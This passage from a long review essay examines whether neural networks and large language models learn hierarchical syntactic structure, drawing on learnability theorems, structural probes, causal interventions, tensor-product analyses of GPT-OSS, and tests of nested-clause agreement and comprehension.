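Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn any such function from a reasonable amount of data if it doesn't have too many terms. Their proof assumes layer-by-layer training, an unusual activation function, and inputs that are independent of each other. The product on its own shows that a hierarchy is not enough for learning if it leaves no trace at the lower levels. The same is true of grammars. A random hierarchy model becomes practically impossible to learn if its rules are chosen to remove the useful correlations.

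In January 2026, Daniely proved the most general of these results in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*. He considers tasks with many labels, such as "curved line", "leaf" and "tree" for a picture. Some labels are simple functions of the input, and the others are simple functions of simpler labels. He showed that a residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, can learn all the labels if it is trained one layer at a time. The data, network size and computing time needed grow only polynomially. Training works without information about which labels are the simple ones. Earlier theorems covered only functions that a shallow circuit can compute, whereas Daniely's covers hierarchies as deep as efficient learning allows.

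The theorem assumes, however, that every training example comes with all the labels that apply to it, including the intermediate ones. Daniely calls this unrealistic, since a picture of a dog usually comes with the label "dog" but not "animal", and hopes later work will remove the assumption. For language, it would be like training a network on sentences with every phrase marked. Marcus doubted that networks would find structure without such help, and the theorem doesn't contradict him.

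Daniely argues that real data are not so far from his assumption, because people who put text and pictures on the internet have in effect supplied an enormous number of labels, from very simple to very complex. He models a human teacher as a circuit, with each label a majority vote among some randomly chosen units, and proves that enough labels of this kind form a hierarchy that a network can learn. Without such labels, he notes, the circuit might be computing a cryptographic function, which nobody could expect to learn from inputs and final answers alone. This is a good reason to think that intermediate labels help, but the theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary text contains enough of them.

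### Ambiguity, depth and real language

In the simplest of these grammars, every tree has the same shape, so a network never has to decide where a constituent ends. English readers do, for example in "the complex houses", where "houses" could be a noun described by "complex" or a verb with "the complex" as its subject. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, therefore let each symbol of a random hierarchy model expand into either two or three others. The number of possible trees then grows exponentially with the length of the string, and a sequence such as "a b c" may be a single constituent or the constituent "a b" followed by the start of another.

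Each training string was labelled with the symbol at the root of its tree, and the network had to name the root symbol of new strings. Parley and colleagues devised an algorithm that measures how neighbouring pairs and triples of symbols correlate with the root, groups those with similar correlations, uses the groups to parse the strings one level up, and repeats the process. The amount of data it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, rather than exponentially with string length. Convolutional networks and transformers needed about as much data as the theory predicted, which suggests that varying trees are not an obstacle in themselves. But the root symbols give the networks information about the top of the tree that a language model doesn't get. In experiments by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, where the shape of the tree was fixed, networks needed about ten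 passes through the data to learn to name the root and about a thousand to learn to fill in missing symbols.

A whole string can also have several trees, as in Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas." Allen-Zhu and Li report that networks of GPT-2's size also learned grammars that produce such strings nearly perfectly, but probes can't test for the correct tree when a string has more than one. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which transformers that had to output the most probable tree did worse than the best algorithm when ambiguity was high.

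The limit on depth is harder to dismiss. Nandakumar and colleagues defend leaving recursion out of their proof by arguing that people rarely nest clauses deeply. That justifies shallow trees, but recursion also means using the same rules again at each level. In English, the noun phrase inside a relative clause follows the same rules as the noun phrase that contains the clause. In the main grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, as in the random hierarchy model, each level has its own symbols and rules. A network can learn these rules separately without learning that a rule can apply inside its own output. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did use one set of rules for every level, but they tested their networks on trees of the same depth as those in training. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of how transformers learn parts of a grammar, notes that transformers do well on many formal languages but have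 trouble with recursion. A fairer test of recursion would train a network on shallow trees and then give it deeper ones.

The artificial task is harder than real language in some ways. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts that linguists have annotated with parse trees. Its sentences average 28 words, and neighbouring words usually reveal which phrase they belong to. A network with 135,000 weights wrote grammatical strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million weights did so 99% of the time. Networks this small could not learn the hardest digit grammar. But the researchers had dropped all the rules that occurred fewer than 50 times and replaced the words with categories such as "plural noun". The resulting simplified English had no meanings or rare constructions, and the question experiments depend on rare constructions to show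 whether a network follows word order or structure.

Real text also contains mistakes. Networks trained only on grammatical digit strings correctly continued about 30% of openings in which the researchers had replaced about 15% of the digits at random. When just a tenth of the training strings contained errors, the figure rose to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error.

These networks also saw far more data, relative to the size of the grammar, than any child. The hardest grammar has three visible symbols and about 55 rules, and the main experiments used 4.9 billion digits to teach it. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a fixed set of 100 million digits, which is still about twice the number of words a child has heard by age five. Experiments on this scale can't settle the part of Marcus's complaint that concerns learning from limited data.

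## Is there hierarchical structure inside trained language models?

With an artificial grammar, researchers know the tree behind every string and can look for it inside the network. For English, they rely on trees that linguists have drawn by hand for tens of thousands of sentences. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a Google transformer that learns by filling in blanks. Both models had learned from plain text, without any trees.

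### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning used dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "cats near dogs sleep", "cats" depends on "sleep", "near" depends on "cats", and "dogs" depends on "near":

```
sleep — cats — near — dogs
```

The distance between two words is the number of links between them. "Dogs" and "sleep" stand next to each other in the sentence but are three links apart in the tree. The probe looks for a table of weights, B, that turns the network's word vectors into points with the same distances:

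d(w_i, w_j) ≈ ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here d is the distance in the tree and h_i is the network's vector for word i. To compute the right-hand side, one subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares each entry and adds up the squares. B is the same for every sentence, and gradient descent chooses it to fit the annotated sentences as closely as possible. Suppose that multiplying by B leaves three numbers for each word:

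```
sleep  (0, 0, 0)
cats   (1, 0, 0)
near   (1, 1, 0)
dogs   (1, 1, 1)
```

Then "dogs" minus "sleep" is (1, 1, 1), and the squares add up to 3. "Dogs" minus "cats" is (0, 1, 1), and the squares add up to 2. The squared distances for all six pairs match the tree. The example works because each link points in its own direction, so the squared lengths add up along the path, as in Pythagoras' theorem. To recover the tree, a program keeps joining the closest words until all are connected. A second probe treats the squared length of a word's vector as the word's depth in the tree, which here gives 0 for "sleep", the main verb, and 3 for "dogs".

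The table shows how often the probes found the right links and the right top word in newspaper sentences:

```

links     top word
each word linked to the next            48.9%       2.9%
ELMo's word vectors, no context         26.8%      54.3%
the same, plus an untrained layer       59.8%      64.4%
ELMo, first layer                       77.0%      86.5%
BERT-large, layer 15                    82.5%      89.4%
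```

B needed to produce only 64 to 128 numbers per word, although the models' own vectors have 768 or 1,024, so the tree takes up a small part of that space.

The recovered trees contain errors. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt shows sentences with more and more nouns between the subject and the verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in the tree, but it also attached "the" to a verb, an error no parser would make.

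Distances also don't distinguish a verb's subject from its object. In both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", each noun is one link from the verb and two from the other noun, and both nouns have the same depth. A perfect score on this test would therefore not show that a network records who chases whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes the general point that these distances were not designed to give the type or direction of a relation, only its presence.

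### Did the probe find the tree or learn to build it?

Researchers train a probe by gradient descent on correct syntax trees, as they would an ordinary parser. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) remarks that the main difference is the researcher's intent. A powerful enough probe could learn to parse from vectors that only identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary answer, drawn at random once and then kept. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. In the version for tree links, each word always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A language model has no reason to encode these answers, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's accuracy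 on the real task and on the arbitrary one its selectivity. On ELMo's first layer they found:

```
                                      real    arbitrary   selectivity
part of speech, linear probe          97.2      71.2         26.0
part of speech, one hidden layer      97.3      92.8          4.5
tree links, bilinear probe            89.0      82.4          6.6
tree links, one hidden layer          92.3      93.0         −0.7
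```

The probe with a hidden layer learned the arbitrary links slightly better than the real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on the real links is poor evidence that ELMo encodes them. Comparisons between layers can mislead too. Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on arbitrary labels, was higher for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify.

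They did not test the structural probe. It is simpler than a probe with a hidden layer, and it found far fewer links in an untrained layer, so much of what it finds in ELMo and BERT must come from their training. But *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that structural probes rely on cues other than syntax, such as how far apart two words are in the sentence or how surprising a word is.

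A probe can also be simple enough to need almost no training. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtracted a model's average vector for ungrammatical sentences from its average vector for grammatical ones. The result is a single direction, θ, and the probe classifies a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ·x is positive. They tested this on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights, and compared each probe with one built from shuffled labels. The direction separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and it also worked for other kinds of error and, to some degree, other languages. At the word just before an error, where there is nothing to detect, the probes scored within three percentage points of those built from shuffled labels.

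Grammaticality is a single yes-or-no property of a whole sentence, though, so a direction for it doesn't show which word attaches to which. Probes also can't establish that a network uses the information they find. In the 2018 experiments on question formation, probes could find the main auxiliary in recurrent networks that still moved the wrong one.

### Changing one direction

Researchers can test for use by changing a network's activity and watching its output. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did so with pairs of openings such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". At a chosen layer and word, the model has a vector b for the first opening and a vector s for the second. The researchers searched for a direction a, of length one, such that the replacement

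b_new = b + (s·a − b·a) a

makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is". The formula takes the part of s that lies along a and leaves everything else in b alone. With b = (3, 1), s = (5, −2) and a = (0, 1), the new vector is (3, −2). In a real model the direction usually cuts across all the entries, so nobody could find it by looking at single units.

Boguraev and colleagues also studied pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and embedded questions ("I know what she saw"). They used four models with 1 billion to about 3.5 billion weights, and fifteen languages, though not every construction exists in every language. A direction found in one language also changed the models' predictions in others. It had much less effect on the other constructions or on nonsensical continuations. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The effect appeared at the subject in early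 layers, then at the words after it, and finally at the word just before the verb.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the individual units in seven models that responded most to each of 67 English constructions. They found that the models' grammatical performance depended on these units. Different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between "these" and "dogs", relied on overlapping sets of units. The same was true in Russian and Chinese.

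These studies show that models use abstract grammatical properties, not just word co-occurrence, but they are weaker evidence that models represent sentences as trees. In the English agreement sentences of Boguraev and colleagues, the subject was always the first noun, so a rule based on word order would identify it as well as one based on a tree. Marcus's reply to Elman also applies here, because a network can get the verb right by tracking only whether the subject is singular or plural, without recording which noun it was. Futrell and Mahowald regard probes and interventions together as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, though they grant that the models' parses can be wrong. A stricter test would move a phrase from one place in the sentence's structure to another.

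### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky himself, published that test in August 2026. They wanted to know whether ordinary trained networks encode sentences as sums of fillers bound to roles. Their method starts with a guess about the roles. The researchers then fit the equation

E ≈ W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where E is the network's own vector, f_i and r_i are the filler and role vectors, and W and b stretch and shift the table into a vector of the right length. Fitting means adjusting all of these until the two sides are close on a training set. For new inputs, the researchers throw away the network's vector, put the equation's result in its place and let the rest of the network continue. If the answer is still right, the equation has captured what the rest of the network relies on.

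They began with small networks that reversed lists of up to six letters. They first tried defining each letter's role as its place counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, an equation could stand in for the encoder of a recurrent network at least 99.98% of the time in all ten runs. The equation failed when every letter had the same role, which ignores the order of the letters. That same scheme worked fairly well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The method can therefore count against a proposed structure as well as support it. Using more roles did not guarantee success, since 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than 21 based on position.

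The researchers then tested seven public language models of up to 27 billion weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked at the vector for the full stop, on the theory that it sums up the sentence before it. In every model, a separate network trained for the purpose could rebuild sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from this vector alone. An equation with three roles, subject, verb and object, could replace the vector without any loss.

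The results for sentences with more varied syntax partly favour Marcus. Roles based on a word's place counted from both ends of the sentence did much better than roles based on its place in a dependency tree. The researchers suspected this was because they had asked for the sentence back in its original order, so they trained new networks to produce a parse tree from the full stop instead. Roles based on word order still did better. The full stop seems to store mainly a sequence, from which the tree can be worked out.

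### Moving "clever"

McCoy and colleagues then studied the vectors of all the words in one model, GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs, turning sentences into the passive, changing past tense to present, and forming questions. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the rest. The researchers then replaced its vectors for the varying part of each problem, in all 25 layers, with vectors computed from an equation. In their best equation, each word's vector contains that word and every word before it, each with a role such as "subject noun" or "object adjective". With these replacements, GPT-OSS did almost as well as before. The biggest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

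An equation that splits a sentence into parts also makes it possible to change one part. Take "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move "clever" to the object, the researchers subtract one pairing and add another:

E_new = E − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

GPT-OSS should then behave as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In practice, the researchers made a version of this edit at every layer and for every word whose vector contained "clever". Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In the tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a prepositional phrase 89.2% and moving a relative clause 95.8%. Moving a relative clause successfully could also require a verb to change from singular to plural.

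GPT-OSS stores a word's identity fairly locally. Editing a word's own vector was almost enough to swap it for another word. Edits that changed a word's role failed much more often unless the researchers also edited the later words' vectors, so the model spreads information about structure over the sentence.

These edits might only be moving "clever" from the second word to the fifth. Equations with roles based purely on word order had, after all, done nearly as well on the language tasks. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits like these:

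```
The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian.

The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.
The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian.
```

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth. In the first pair, the word moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, an edit computed for one sentence would work on the other. Instead, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. Of the sixteen mismatched combinations tested, twelve succeeded 7% of the time or less. The other four, all with relative clauses, succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time, so word order still plays some part there.

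This is close to the test Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard requires. The edits changed where a phrase attaches, and the output changed to match. The claim that networks' representations are flat is wrong for the kinds of sentence in the study.

### Pairings the equation had not met

Good approximations don't by themselves establish that fillers and roles are separate pieces, because the equation could have one unrelated vector for "doctor as subject", another for "doctor as object", and so on. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairings out when they fitted it. For example, "scientist" might appear in the training sentences but never as the subject. If the network stored every pairing as a separate unit, the equation could do no better than put the leftover words into the leftover places at random, which gives a success rate of 1/n! for n missing pairings, or one in six for three.

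The equations beat this baseline in nearly every network, and in GPT-OSS they did so on five of the six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, which scored 43% in a preliminary run with two missing pairings, where guessing would give 50%. The other tasks scored between 94% and 100%. The result depended on a penalty that discourages the equation from using more dimensions than it needs. For three of the language models' full-stop vectors, accuracy with five missing pairings was between 86% and 90% with the penalty and zero without it. This dependence is reasonable because an equation with enough dimensions can fit its training data by giving every pairing its own vector, which does not generalize to the missing pairings.

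The researchers withheld pairings from the equation, but GPT-OSS had surely been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject. So the experiment is evidence about how the model organizes familiar material, and it doesn't test how a network handles combinations that are new to it.

### Slots or trees?

The study's biggest weakness is that the researchers supplied the roles. They wrote parsing rules for each task, and the method only checks whether those roles fit. McCoy and colleagues point out that a successful equation may also include distinctions the network doesn't make. For example, an equation that uses each letter's place from both ends could perfectly match a network that tracks only its place from the left. The edits reduce this worry, because an edit based on a distinction the network doesn't make should not have a specific effect.

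A role like "object adjective" is also a slot in a sentence pattern, and a list of slots is not by itself a tree. For a sentence with two clauses joined by "and", the researchers used six roles, including a separate subject role for each clause. Some roles in the GPT-OSS tasks do describe a path through a tree, such as the adjective of the object of a prepositional phrase attached to the subject, but in the equation each path is one indivisible role with its own vector.

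This matters when phrases nest. Suppose a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase in three ways. A sentence then has three slots for nouns one level down, nine at two levels and 243 at five, and each needs its own vector. Smolensky's scheme for nesting avoids this by reusing the same few roles at every level. McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products can have recursive structure but that they used only indivisible roles. None of the sentences they gave the seven models had one relative clause inside another. Their results would fit either a network with a large but fixed set of slots or one that builds trees of any depth. One could tell these apart by fitting the equation without a deeper level and checking whether roles from the shallower levels predict it.

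McCoy and colleagues also relate their results to the old debate over symbols and networks. They reject the view that networks make symbols unnecessary, and also the view, which they attribute to Marcus and to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that a successful network must implement a symbol system. They favour Smolensky's position that networks only approximate one. One of their reasons is that the edits worked about 90% of the time instead of always, but this is weak evidence, since slightly wrong roles would have the same effect. Another result is better evidence. The network that rebuilt complex sentences from GPT-OSS's full stop got 71% exactly right when given the real vectors from the middle layer, but 96% when given the equation's versions, even though it had trained only on real ones. The most natural explanation is that the real vectors contain the structure plus noise, and the equation removes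 the noise.

### Features in a long list

Much research on the internals of language models assumes something closer to Marcus's picture. According to the linear representation hypothesis, as McCoy and colleagues describe it, a vector is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network built on this idea. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of a model's vectors as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers at Anthropic used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

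A plain list of concepts has the binding problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because it doesn't record which concept fills which role. A separate entry for every pairing, such as "cats as subject", would avoid the problem, but the missing-pairings experiment is evidence that networks don't rely only on such entries. McCoy and colleagues tested their reasoning on networks they had built by hand. The equation handled new pairings when the network bound fillers to roles systematically, and failed when the network gave each pairing an unrelated vector. Most of the trained networks behaved like the systematic ones, though the researchers allow that networks may also store some pairings as separate concepts.

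The two pictures are similar in that a tensor-product representation is also a sum, with one term for each pairing, and a sparse autoencoder could list the terms. They differ on whether the terms are themselves made of reusable parts. A sparse autoencoder cannot settle that, because it returns a list whatever it is given. Boguraev and colleagues add that these tools find seemingly meaningful features even in untrained networks, and that the features change from one training run to the next. They also cite a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders found grammatical features that several languages share, though a feature such as one for "plural" doesn't record what is plural.

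### Taxonomies of concepts

Features could also be arranged by kind, so that the vector for "corgi" contains the one for "dog", which contains the one for "animal". In 2024 Kiho Park, Victor Veitch and colleagues argued that language models represent these hierarchies using perpendicular vectors. For example, if animal is (1, 0, 0), dog is (1, 1, 0) and corgi is (1, 1, 1), then the step from animal to dog is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Changing dog to cat, at (1, −1, 0), therefore leaves the animal component unchanged. Park and colleagues reported this geometry in Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by kind.

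Two directions picked at random among 2,048 dimensions are typically within a degree or two of perpendicular, so unrelated concepts can produce much the same pattern as related ones. Researchers therefore need to check whether "dog" and "animal" fit the pattern better than "dog" and "furniture" do. A taxonomy is also easier for a network to represent than the structure of a sentence. Because a taxonomy never changes, a network can represent it with a flat list, switching on "corgi", "dog" and "animal" together. That doesn't work for "cats that chase dogs sleep", because which words attach to which depends on the sentence.

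## Do language models handle nested sentences correctly?

The edits to GPT-OSS's vectors show that a trained model can use the structure of a sentence, but not how reliably models do this or how much nesting they can handle. Researchers usually test reliability and depth of nesting through a model's behavior, by comparing the probabilities it gives to different words or by asking it questions about a sentence.

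The oldest of these tests uses subject-verb agreement. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, gives a sentence that opens with "The students enrolled in the program in the Department where my colleague teaches", followed by the verb "submit". The verb is plural to agree with "students", but three singular nouns come between them, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "submits". Each added phrase moves the subject further from its verb in the string, but in the syntax tree the whole noun phrase still combines directly with the verb phrase.

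A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one because its words are more common. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, note that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times as likely. Researchers therefore keep the opening the same and compare two forms of one verb, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They also test singular subjects, in case the model gives "are" a higher probability whatever the subject.

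Tal Linzen and colleagues ran this test on neural networks in 2016. Their LSTM matched verbs to subjects with high accuracy, but it made more errors as more nouns came between subject and verb. People show a similar pattern. A network could still get some help from meaning, since certain nouns and verbs often occur together. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues reduced that help in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) by replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type, leaving the sentences grammatical but meaningless. Their recurrent networks still chose the right verb form well above chance. Later transformers did better. Futrell and Mahowald show that GPT-2 prefers the correct verb in all but a few cases, on sentences where people produce the right form 85% of the time.

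### A clause inside a clause

In most of these sentences the subject is also the first noun, so matching the verb to the first noun would give the right form. That rule fails for the inner verb of "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are for his car." The subject of "holds" is "man", which is neither the first noun nor the nearest.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on nested sentences. In short ones, such as "The keys that the man holds are", the models almost always got the inner verb right. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", all four fell below chance when "man" was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural, choosing "hold" more often than "holds".

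Matching the verb to the first noun or the nearest one does not explain this failure. Either rule would also give the wrong verb in the mirror image, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", but the GPT-2 models did not fall below chance there. All the models made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, so the surrounding plurals probably interfered more than singulars would have. The models also did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", although it is further from its subject than the inner verb is from its own.

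Recurrent networks also have trouble when one long-distance dependency between subject and verb is nested inside another. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes a network in which a few units carry the subject's number over long distances. While those units hold the outer subject's number, the network can't store the number of a second subject whose verb is also some way off. Other units handle verbs that come right after their subjects, so nested clauses of that kind cause little trouble. The network can therefore track only one long-distance subject at a time, whereas a parser with a stack could track several. Tracking one is enough for most text, because long dependencies are rarely nested. This is good evidence for Marcus's view that networks of the time relied on substitutes for hierarchical structure.

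People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they still perform above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short in recursive processing. But their human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, while they tested GPT-2 in English.

Andrew Lampinen raised a more serious objection in 2024. As Lappin reports, he pointed out that the people had received instructions, while the models had to continue the sentences without any preparation. Lampinen gave two versions of the language model Chinchilla two example sentences before each test, which is less information than the people got. The version with 7 billion weights then did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion beat people on nearly every structure, and both improved further with eight examples. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human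 data and, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after training.

Two examples are too few to teach a model English grammar, so it must already have had most of the ability. The GPT-2 scores therefore measured what a model does by default, which can be worse than what it is able to do. The default still matters, because a system that always built the right syntax tree would not need examples to get the verb right.

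### Asking who did what

Comprehension questions can show which noun a network took as the subject, because the network has to answer with that noun. Marcus objected to Elman that correct subject-verb agreement can't show this.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on questions about complex sentences. One type of sentence had two nested clauses, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by "Who did the student like?" OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% of these questions correctly, compared with 35% for Gemma 4B, a small model, and 32.3% for people.

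The comparison with people is unequal again, this time in the models' favour. Participants saw one word at a time for 0.4 seconds each, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer, while the models had the whole sentence available throughout. Lappin cites an argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen that models now beat people on most linguistic tasks because a transformer can look back at every earlier word, which people can't do from memory.

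Answering the question is also easier than parsing the whole sentence, because the question always concerns the innermost clause. In the example, the answer is the noun just before "that the student", so a model could find "the teacher" from word order alone, without working out who called or who sat. So 98% is strong evidence that these models are not confused by such sentences, but weaker evidence that they recover the whole syntactic tree.

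Models did worse when they had to drop a first reading, as in "The complex houses married soldiers", where "houses" is a verb. On four types of these garden-path sentences, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% at low reasoning effort, while people averaged 25.8%. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score on each type by 29 to 55 percentage points.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, designed a harder test of nesting. They wrote 360 sentences with between one and six nested clauses and asked about every noun in each, so a shortcut that works only for the innermost clause would not be enough. Half of the sentences describe likely events, and the other half have the same structure but pair nouns with unlikely verbs, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Here the waiter delivered the mail, but a system that relies on which words usually go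 together will answer that the mailman did.

They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning, meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For Claude, the share of correct answers to the simplest questions, such as "What did the waiter do?", was:

```
nested clauses                     1      2      3      4      5      6
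no reasoning, likely events      99.2   88.4   84.1   87.0   83.9   80.9
no reasoning, unlikely events    95.4   81.8   66.9   53.0   51.0   43.0
reasoning, likely events        100.0   99.5   97.9   97.4   99.5   94.6
reasoning, unlikely events       99.2   93.4   93.4   93.4   93.1   91.9
```

Without reasoning, Claude could follow one nested clause whatever the sentence meant. With more clauses, it did much better when the events were likely, so by the sixth level a good part of its success came from knowledge of the world. Madhusudan and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of how much models rely on association instead of structural analysis. They argue that a model that built the structure would do equally well on sentences about likely and unlikely events.

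That standard may be too strict. A reader who remembers the structure unreliably does well to consider which events are likely, and people often do. The gap shows that the models track structure less well as depth increases, not that they can't track it at all. The study's human comparison is too small to help. Three volunteers answered questions on each of eight sentences, and their accuracy on likely events rose from 39% at three clauses to 72% at four, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on the particular sentence.

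With reasoning, the decline nearly disappeared on these questions. This fits the theoretical results showing that writing out steps helps transformers. On harder questions about chains of cause and effect, Claude with reasoning scored only about 60% at the sixth level. Those questions are a poorer test of syntax. For instance, the answer key gives "none" as the consequence of the dog's involvement in "The dog that the mailman startled barked."

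Some of the written reasoning contained clear structural errors. In a sentence where a teacher read a mailman his rights, though not in so many words, Gemini answered that nobody had directly read him his rights. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude did so after 601 tokens.

These results also bear on an argument about competence, the knowledge of a language, and performance, the use people make of it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) attributes people's trouble with nested clauses to limited memory and time. People's grammar allows any depth, which explains why the difficulty grows gradually instead of starting at some fixed level. The paper argues that the distinction does not apply to language models, because there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change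 how they handle nesting. Claude's scores are a counterexample, since its trouble with nesting also grew gradually with depth, and room to write raised its accuracy on the most deeply nested unlikely sentences from 43% to 92%.

### Murphy and Marcus test o3-mini

Marcus and five co-authors reached a much more negative conclusion in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, December 2025). They ran 26 prompts three times each on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with its effort set to high. The title is broader than the test, since it refers to ChatGPT in general. The February 2025 preprint had "o3" in place of "ChatGPT" in its title, but o3 is a larger model than o3-mini and later scored 98% on Amouyal and colleagues' nested sentences.

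Five of the prompts dealt directly with clauses nested inside clauses. The model correctly accepted "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", in which the verb "dog" means "follow", so the sentence says that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The researchers then asked it to pretend that "glart" is both a noun for a kind of alien creature and a verb meaning "please". By analogy, "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical, and means that glarts that other glarts please also please glarts. Adding another "glarts" leaves one noun without a grammatical role, but the model called the six-word string grammatical. It also accepted an eight-word string with three extra nouns, and drew a syntax tree for it that didn't match the words.

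The researchers also asked the model whether "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is acceptable. The sentence has three subjects but only two verbs. "Had hired" goes with "the hospital" and "met" goes with "the doctor", so "the nurse" has no verb. The model accepted the sentence, and when the researchers asked for a tree, it added a second "met".

This is a structural error, but people make it too. The psycholinguists Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that English speakers rated sentences with the middle verb missing as no worse than complete ones. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison. Without them, this prompt can't show whether a model lacks hierarchical structure or loses track of it as people do.

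Researchers asked a model in a single prompt to judge whether 16 sentences were grammatical, which in many cases depended on what "himself" or "each other" can refer to. The model recognized all 11 ungrammatical sentences, such as "Kim expects Saul to like herself" and "Who does Diane wonder whether Cooper likes?", but it also rejected three of the five that the researchers consider grammatical.

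The model got 13 of 16 sentences right, where rejecting everything would have scored 11. One of its three errors, "John likes Mary's picture of himself", is a poor test because the standard version of Chomsky's own theory of such pronouns rules the sentence out. Another, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", makes sense only if Saul is a prize, and the researchers suggest that he could be a pet or a robot. The third, which begins "We think that they expected that pictures of each other", is better evidence against the model because "each other" can easily refer to "they".

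Many of the remaining prompts tested something other than nesting. The model had trouble producing a sentence that was ungrammatical rather than just strange, and it wrongly accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". Murphy and colleagues conclude that language models can represent "horizontal" relations between words but are much worse at the "vertical" relations of a tree. They call their report preliminary and their sample small, and acknowledge that the bad trees may reflect trouble with drawing rather than syntax.

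### Judging a sentence and predicting one

Futrell and Mahowald replied that the "glarts" prompt holds models to an unreasonable standard. They are professional linguists and weren't sure how to answer it themselves. The prompt doesn't specify whether "glart" takes an object, or whether its subject pleases someone or feels pleased. When they tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, it produced the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted, with a note that the answer could change if the verb's roles were reversed.

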